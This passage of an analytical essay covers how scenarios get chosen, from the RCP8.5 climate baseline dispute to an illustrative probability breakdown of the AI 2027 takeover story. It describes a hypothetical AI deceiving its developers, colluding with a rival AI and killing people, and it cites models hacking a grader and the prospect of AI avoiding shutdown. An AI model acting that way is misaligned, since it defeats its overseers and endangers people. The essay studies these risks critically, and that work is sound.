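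Technical convenience is part of the answer. Climate models produce natural ups and downs, as the real climate does, and a small change is hard to see among them. Scenario developers wrote that the gap between the highest and lowest pathways gave "a good signal-to-noise ratio", as Pielke and Ritchie quote them. Modellers can also reduce the noise by averaging more runs, but seeing a change half as large equally clearly takes four times as many. RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 differ by 5.9 watts per square metre in 2100, while RCP4.5 and RCP2.6 differ by only 1.9. If the changes in climate are proportional to the forcing, replacing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 multiplies the number of runs needed by:

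(5.9 / 1.9)² ≈ 9.6

Modellers also kept using an extreme scenario partly out of habit. The developers of the successor scenarios found that forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre could arise only "under a relatively narrow range of circumstances", but modellers still gave SSP5-8.5 the highest priority so that they could compare new results with a decade of old ones. Pielke and Ritchie trace this habit to 1990, when the IPCC's first business-as-usual scenario had almost the same concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100 as the top scenario of its 2021 report.

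Climate modellers mostly describe RCP8.5 as honest worst-case planning. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey 2026), the MIT energy modeller Jennifer Morris compares it to buying insurance, which people do because of the worst outcomes, not the likely ones. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that". Schmidt's memory of colleagues asking for a worst case supports him. But Riahi and colleagues had called it a version of business as usual, which is not how people describe the disasters they insure against. Van Vuuren's account matches what the climate modellers wanted more closely than what the energy modellers wrote.

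None of these causes explains why the label lasted, which Pielke attributes to institutions. Researchers who needed a baseline had only one pathway classed as a baseline, the IPCC emphasised what the literature emphasised, and journalists reported the most alarming results. Striking results also appealed to journal editors and university press offices. He and Ritchie see no need to assume bad faith or a conspiracy. Striking results can be rewarded without anyone choosing a scenario for effect. If a hundred teams picked their scenarios at random and newspapers covered the ten most dramatic findings, RCP8.5 would still dominate the news.

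Some evidence of a motive comes from an earlier dispute. When the IPCC published its scenarios in 2000 without naming a baseline, some environmental groups objected that this would suggest emissions might fall modestly without climate policy. Pielke and Ritchie infer that the groups feared people would lose a reason to act. If so, the groups were judging scenarios by their usefulness in prompting action, but they didn't design RCP8.5.

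Convenience and inertia probably account for most of the scenario's use in physical climate science, and the rewards for striking results probably helped the misleading label survive. Counts of papers can't settle this, because they don't distinguish papers written to win headlines from papers written to match older results.

### How the US government used the dispute

The Trump administration opposes most climate policy, so it benefits when climate change looks less dangerous. In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order on "gold-standard science" that cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading the public. McSweeney and colleagues reproduce the passage, which calls RCP8.5 "a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions" and adds that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Both points are fair, but they also suited a plan that predated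 the administration. In Project 2025, a list of policies for Trump's second term, the conservative Heritage Foundation had proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" from day one.

Trump's own post of May 16, 2026 was much less accurate. He wrote that the United Nations' top climate committee had "just admitted" that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC has published nothing calling any scenario wrong. Trump also left out news that didn't suit him, namely that the new set of scenarios no longer has a path that limits warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot, and that van Vuuren said the world was heading for 2.5 to 3°C.

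Accounts of the administration's August 2026 proposal differ. Dessler says that it would "basically" remove the highest scenarios from the Fifth National Climate Assessment. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) write in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that it would add caveats calling the worst-case projections implausible. Frazin (2026) quotes in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* an instruction to federal agencies not to treat the worst case as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant". If Frazin's description is right, the scenarios would stay in the report, but agencies would have little reason to use them.

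In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees that RCP8.5 is not a central or expected scenario but wants the whole proposal withdrawn. Kopp points out that people who design flood defences or stress-test banks routinely plan for events they don't expect.

Kopp also gives figures that help to check the proposal for bias without guessing at anyone's intentions. He cites projections from Resources for the Future, a research organisation, that put the chance of forcing exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 at 0.5 percent and the chance of it staying below 2.6 at 1 percent. The assessment's lowest scenario, SSP1-1.9, reaches only 1.9 watts, and Kopp considers it even less likely than the highest. Yet Pacenza and colleagues note that officials proposed no caveat for the lowest scenario. Officials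 could defend the difference on the grounds that nobody mistakes the most optimistic scenario for business as usual, although by Dessler's count the assessment never called RCP8.5 business as usual either.

The administration had already halted work on the next assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the people drafting it. Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan* (2026) reports that it took the current assessment offline that summer. These actions and the missing caveat make motivated choice the most likely explanation for the proposal.

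RCP8.5 is still a poor baseline, whatever officials hoped to gain by criticising it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an earlier case, in 2018, when the White House used the scenario against climate science to dismiss a report by 13 federal agencies. That report did present RCP8.5 as where the world was heading. Pielke and Ritchie, who support climate policy, wrote in 2021 that opponents of it who were exploiting the misuse of RCP8.5 "have a good point".

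### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

AI companies face the opposite suspicion, that they exaggerate the danger of their own products. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous investment and are considering share sales that could value them at a trillion dollars. Investors will pay most for the most powerful technology in history, and saying that AI could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anybody intends them to.

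The subtitle of *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, calls extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But Ball also mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Neither man was selling AI, so although the industry may have spread the story, it didn't invent it.

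Resignations are better evidence against the advertising theory. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" and saying that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". It is hard to see his post as a sales pitch, because few companies would advertise by calling their own managers reckless. People who resign may still own shares or enjoy the attention, though, and sincere people can be wrong.

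Calls for regulation are weaker evidence. In March 2023 prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI systems. A pause would have cost the leading companies sales, so the letter is hard to explain as a sales tactic. However, one signatory, Elon Musk, founded a rival AI company that year and could have used the time to catch up. Large companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

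AI companies also have commercial reasons to prefer mild scenarios, because frightened customers may stay away and frightened voters may demand strict laws. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The ones he describes advertise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Companies apparently don't expect fear to win over ordinary customers, even if it impresses investors.

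The most profitable story for an AI company is probably that AI will soon be immensely powerful and will stay under control. That gives the company a motive to exaggerate the chance that such AI is built soon and play down the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Suppose the best estimates are a 40 percent chance that somebody builds extremely powerful AI within a decade and a 20 percent chance that such an AI causes a catastrophe, which gives an overall risk of 8 percent. If the company's bias shifts these figures to 80 and 5 percent, the overall risk falls to 4 percent. If it shifts them to 80 and 15 percent, the overall risk rises to 12 percent. Knowing that the company has a motive doesn't show whether its overall estimate is too high or too low, so people still have to check each stage.

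### Which arguments people get to hear

Even if nobody has a motive, the arguments that reach the public may be a biased sample. People who find an AI catastrophe plausible may spend years developing the case for it, while people who find the idea silly will usually work on something else. Suppose 20 equally good arguments exist on each side, and worried researchers working full time find 16 of theirs while sceptics working in their spare time find 4. A fair-minded reader who weighs all the published arguments will think the case for catastrophe is four times as strong as the case against it, even though the two are equally strong.

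The way arguments spread can make this worse. A newcomer raises an objection, then drops it when people who have heard it many times give a practised answer. The next newcomer does the same with a different objection. Each answer may only partly meet the objection, but nobody adds up the doubts that remain.

Religions have a similar advantage, because far more people work full time defending a faith than criticising it. But biologists also have a ready answer to every creationist argument, and they are right. So an uneven supply of arguments makes winning debates weak evidence for a conclusion, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. The bias should also shrink with time, because people often find the best objections early, and critics have now had many years to look.

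Selection affects sceptics as well. Sceptics who study the subject and become worried stop being sceptics, so the people still making the sceptical case will tend to be those who were hardest to persuade or who looked into it least. AI companies lose some of their most worried employees when people like Coxon resign, which leaves the remaining staff calmer on average, although other worried people join to work on safety. Newspapers have more room for a short, confident dismissal than for a long technical one, so the public may never see the best reasons for doubt.

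The obvious remedy is to pay capable sceptics to study the question for as long as worried researchers have, and then have each side examine the other's case. Forecasters from both camps have examined each other's arguments in this way in a structured exchange.

### Checking a choice without guessing the motive

A person's motive affects how much weight to give their word. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 roofs in a town need replacing. An independent surveyor would condemn 160 of the bad roofs and, by mistake, 80 of the good ones. If she condemns yours, there is a 67 percent chance it is bad. A roofer who earns money from new roofs would condemn 196 of the bad ones and 640 of the good ones. If he condemns yours, the chance it is bad is 23 percent, barely above the 20 percent chance before he inspected it.

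A roofer's warning that your roof is unsafe is almost no evidence by itself, because he profits from repairs, but his motive doesn't make the roof any safer than average. If he shows you a rotten beam, his motive hardly matters, because you can see the beam yourself. If he says the roof is fine, he is more credible than a surveyor, because he is speaking against his own interest. Criticism of RCP8.5 from Hausfather and Peters, who want strong climate policy, deserves extra weight for the same reason.

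A motive is a reason to check a choice, but it can't refute the conclusion. One check that doesn't require knowing people's motives is whether they apply the same standard to both ends of the range. ScenarioMIP dropped the old scenarios with very high emissions and many with very low emissions. The August proposal failed this check because officials added caveats only at the top of the range. Likewise, anyone who rejects an AI takeover scenario because its steps have no probabilities should also ask for probabilities in a scenario where companies keep control of increasingly capable systems for 50 years.

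People can also publish their reasons for choosing a scenario before they know the results. ScenarioMIP began with a meeting in 2023, invited comments from scientists and the public on a draft, and published its final choices before modelling centres had produced their first results. Van Vuuren says some participants had expected a more extreme top scenario. Publishing early didn't rule out motivated choice, because the designers could still predict roughly how much warming each path would cause, but it gave critics stated reasons to test.

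The Fifth National Climate Assessment had a similar safeguard. According to Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), the people writing the assessment were told to assess the most recent research but were not told which research to include, and the public could comment several times. In 2026, officials singled out particular scenarios in the finished report and gave the public 15 days to respond. Writers of AI scenarios could say at the start whether each step will be the most likely development or merely a possible one, so that readers can check whether they followed that standard.

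Reporting results for several scenarios helps too. If a study finds crop losses of 4 percent on a moderate emissions path and 15 percent on an extreme one, a journalist can still print only the larger figure, but anyone who opens the study can see how much that figure depends on the scenario. An AI company could do the same by estimating the risk from its systems under slow, moderate and fast progress.

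Reporting results for several scenarios works only if the scenarios differ in the assumptions that matter. Pielke and Ritchie found that the baselines behind the IPCC's reports all treated coal as the world's most attractive fuel. Even in the greenest of the newer baselines, coal use stayed above today's level until after 2080. A researcher could have reported results for all of these baselines and still repeated the same mistake about coal.

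## A full check of one AI threat model, step by step

Engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened, and they can share a mistaken assumption without noticing. In the early 1970s, no commercial reactor had suffered a core meltdown. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that one was very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a commission official, directed a three-year investigation, published in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study.

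They used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines conjunctive and disjunctive models. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree, like the one for a car that won't start, works back from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each branch that ends in a meltdown, then add the results.

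### What the reactor engineers got wrong

Critics attacked the results so strongly that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound. They couldn't tell whether Rasmussen's team had overestimated or underestimated the probability of a meltdown, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. People who thought the study too pessimistic also thought it understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average result was 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

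Part of the trouble was how the team estimated failures with a common cause. A reactor shuts down when control rods slide into its core, and the team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. The chance for a single rod was about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that stops all three, they fail together once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer either method. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

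An accident had already shown how much common causes matter. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and were relying on a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. Rasmussen's team had handled common causes badly, which may have lowered their risk estimate, but they had also not counted this kind of improvisation, which raised it.

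The NRC accepted the review and told its staff to use the method with caution. Two months later, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had ranked both among the important dangers, and that ranking turned out to be more useful than its estimate of the total risk. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by Tom Wellock, regulators slowly returned to the method, now using it to make reactors safer rather than to prove them safe.

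### Adapting the method to AI

Engineers can look up how often a valve sticks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI is harder to assess because a system can fail in ways that nobody put on the diagram. The paper's version of the method asks assessors to estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures, and to record every assumption in writing.

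Researchers have gone further with narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks such as ransomware into steps, and experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts also give confidence intervals and follow a protocol designed to reduce overconfidence.

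There is still no agreed best practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which modellers can rarely justify. Checking every pair of parameters for dependence is a lot of work, because 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45.

Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of human experts, which risks understating the uncertainty again. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The middle 90 percent of estimates from 1,321 human AI researchers ran from zero to 70 percent. The models' narrower range probably reflects training on much the same text rather than greater knowledge.

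### The procedure

The steps below borrow from reactor engineering and from the mistakes people made with RCP8.5.

1. Fix the outcome and the date by which it must happen.
2. Label the scenario as a forecast, a baseline or a stress test.
3. Write out every stage, including those the author left unstated.
4. Mark each stage as required or optional.
5. Give each required stage a range of probabilities, conditional on the earlier stages, and note the evidence.
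6. Multiply the stages, then add other routes to the same outcome.
7. Estimate the chance of survival separately and compare the answers.
8. Find which stage, and which assumption shared by several stages, changes the answer most.
9. Write down what would make you revise the scenario or retire it.

### Setting up the race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, humans go extinct in mid-2030. To allow for delays, the outcome checked here is human extinction caused by AI by the end of 2035. A permanent AI takeover by the same date is a separate, broader outcome, because an AI could take control and leave people alive.

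The outcome is easy to leave vague. "Doom" has several meanings, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

Readers can also mistake the forecast date of AGI for a date of extinction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a critique that opens with the race ending, reports that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker adds that Alexander has given no dates, but that 2027 was the authors' most likely year. However, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and even in the race ending nearly everybody lives until 2030.

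AI 2027 presents its race ending as a best guess, so the ending counts as a forecast. In it, AI takes over AI research and within months produces a superintelligence. Training has given this AI goals of its own, and it works against the company that built it. Researchers notice the signs, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the attempted fixes fail. Politicians and generals come to depend on the AI's successor, which makes a secret deal with a Chinese AI. Eventually robots do all the work the AI needs, and it kills people with biological weapons.

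Two other stages get less attention. The AI has to make its successor loyal to itself, which means solving a problem its own makers failed to solve. And once in complete control, it must prefer killing people to leaving them alone. In the story, people have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels. But an AI that cared about people even slightly could probably spare them some land without giving up much, so the ending depends on the AI caring almost nothing about them.

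Many of the details are optional. An AI could take over without China stealing an earlier model, without a whistleblower and without one company having a comfortable lead. AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that lead and has two rivals only a month behind. The biological weapons are also optional, since an AI with an army of drones would have other methods.

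### Putting in the numbers

That leaves five broad stages. The percentages in this table are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own. Each is conditional on the stages above it. The fifth column gives the range for the chance of extinction when that row's stage varies from its low to its high figure and the other stages stay at their middle figures.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Resulting chance of extinction | Evidence |
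|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research by the end of 2030 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 1.0–2.2 | Measured speed-ups |
| This produces an AI able to overpower humanity by the end of 2033 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 0.7–2.7 | Trends, then judgement |
| The AI's goals lead it to seek control | 5 | 30 | 80 | 0.3–4.5 | Experiments on weaker AI |
| People fail to stop it | 10 | 40 | 80 | 0.4–3.4 | Mostly judgement |
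| It kills everyone by the end of 2035 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 0.4–3.4 | Judgement |

Directly relevant measurements exist only for the automation of research, such as METR's estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even from these, we can learn little about whether AI can choose what to research. The evidence about the AI's goals comes from experiments and incidents. *AI 2027* cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system after writing "let's hack" in their reasoning. That is good evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but weak evidence that a far more capable AI would try to take over the world. The last two stages depend on how governments would behave in a crisis and on what an AI that doesn't exist yet would do with its power.

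Multiplying the first four middle figures gives the chance of a takeover by this route:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.042

Multiplying by the last factor, 0.4, gives a 1.7 percent chance of extinction. The chance is 0.004 percent if every stage is at its low figure and 37 percent if every stage is at its high one.

Those extremes require all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. A common way to combine independent errors is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root, which here gives a narrower range of roughly 0.1 to 7 percent. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for Carlsmith's six premises, so anyone who reported only the narrower range would understate the uncertainty, as Rasmussen's team did.

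The exact story is far less likely than extinction by this general route. Suppose that, if AI does cause extinction this way, six of the optional details each have an independent 50 percent chance of being right. The chance of the exact story is then 1.7 percent divided by 2⁶, or about 1 in 3,800. One detail, the leading company's comfortable lead, already looks doubtful. A critic can easily show that the exact story is improbable, but doing so barely affects the 1.7 percent estimate for the general route.

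Other routes raise the total. People might build a superintelligence by 2033 without AI doing most of the research. If that has a 10 percent chance in the 30 percent of cases where research isn't automated in time, and the later figures stay the same, it adds:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0036

The chance of a takeover is then 4.6 percent, and the chance of a takeover that leads to extinction is 1.8 percent. Someone who also sees a 0.5 percent chance that people use AI to make pathogens that kill everyone would put the total chance of extinction from AI at about 2.3 percent.

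### Checking from the survival side

On the middle figures, and leaving out the extra routes, the possible results by 2035 are as follows.

| Result | Chance (percent) |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't take over AI research in time | 30 |
| It does, but no superintelligence follows in time | 35 |
| A superintelligence exists and doesn't seek control | 24.5 |
| It seeks control, but people stop it | 6.3 |
| AI takes over | 4.2 |

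In 65 of every 100 cases, people are safe because AI isn't powerful enough by the deadline. That may only postpone the danger. If somebody were certain to build a superintelligence eventually and the figures for the later steps didn't change, the chance of a takeover would be 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent.

This table rearranges the earlier numbers, so it can't reveal a mistake in them. A better test is to estimate directly, ideally before filling in the stages, how likely people are to stay in control if a superintelligence exists in 2033. The stages imply 88 percent. Someone whose direct estimate is 70 percent has contradicted their own table and needs to decide which number they believe. Using 70 percent would raise the chance of a takeover from 4.2 to 10.5 percent.

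### What moves the answer most

The figure for the AI's goals affects the total most in this example. Moving it from low to high makes extinction 16 times as likely. Doing the same for automated research, the best-measured stage, has the smallest effect, slightly more than doubling the likelihood.

The most important shared assumption is probably speed, because it affects three stages. Suppose that progress after automation is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the chances of a superintelligence in time, of its seeking control and of people failing to stop it are 80, 45 and 65 percent. If it is slow, they are 20, 15 and 15 percent. Each pair averages to the middle figure in the table, but the chance of all three together is:

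0.5 × (0.80 × 0.45 × 0.65) + 0.5 × (0.20 × 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.119

Multiplying the averages gives only 0.06. If a superintelligence arrives by 2033, progress was probably fast, so the conditional figures for the next two stages should have been about 39 and 61 percent instead of 30 and 40. Accounting for this shared cause raises the chance of a takeover from 4.2 to 8.3 percent. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with the control rods.

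Finally, the estimate needs conditions for changing it. *AI 2027* says its story would be "more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still reasoned in English that mostly reflected what they were doing. Bad goals would then be much easier to notice. Other conditions follow from the table. If AI does nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and no superintelligence results, the second figure should fall a lot. If researchers keep catching models that work against their developers after training meant to prevent it, the figure for goals should rise.

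If AI hasn't taken over research by the end of 2030, this version of the forecast will have failed, and people should retire it, though they could keep the story as a stress test. The argument over RCP8.5 might have been much shorter if the scenario's developers had named a level of coal use in 2020 that would disqualify it as a baseline.

### The same steps for a reassuring argument

Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which is that people will have several chances to step in before AI becomes able to destroy them, so they will probably use one. The argument is a forecast, and the outcome to check is that people keep control until the end of 2035. Its unstated stages are that people notice the danger at a checkpoint, agree about it, have the power to act, and stop others from carrying on.

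Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each of four checkpoints. If the checkpoints are independent, people fail at all four only 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, of the time.

The race ending has about four checkpoints of its own. The safety team asks to suspend the AI, the press publishes the leaked warning, the committee votes, and China offers concessions for a pause. All four fail largely because the Americans are afraid of losing their lead, or don't want to give it up. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a race so intense that each checkpoint fails 80 percent of the time, and that otherwise each fails 17.5 percent of the time. People still succeed at each checkpoint 70 percent of the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now:

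0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.175⁴ = 0.083

That is ten times the original answer. The argument is still fairly reassuring, because the checkpoints are only needed if there is a dangerous AI to stop. Replacing the 40 percent in the first table with 8.3 percent gives a 0.9 percent chance of a takeover. But the argument seemed to imply 0.09 percent, and almost all of the difference comes from one common cause.

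The estimate should also rise sharply if a checkpoint fails. On these figures, a single failure raises the chance that the race is intense from 20 to 53 percent. Someone who relies on checkpoints should be much more worried the first time people ignore a serious warning, even though three checkpoints remain.

### When sceptics and worried experts checked each other

Two people can follow these steps carefully and still disagree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much debate could reduce such disagreement. The study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and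 met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 percent, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent.

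The concerned group's estimates fell only slightly, and not mainly because of the sceptics' arguments. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about the first stage of the threat model doesn't explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

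Timing explains more of the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. These outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so part of the agreement may come from the broader definition.

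The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person at 25 percent who sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring result. That result would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out at the present one:

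0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The experiment was small, and the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show that nobody can be persuaded. It also took place before most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research appeared. But it suggests that a careful check will more often show people where they disagree than end the disagreement. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems and tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and a five-stage table is such an argument, however carefully someone fills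 it in.

Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts in the institute's 2022 contest were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups could greatly underestimate the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

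People may not need to agree on the risk before they act. The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32 percent. One sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance were both "too damn high", so the policy response should be the same.
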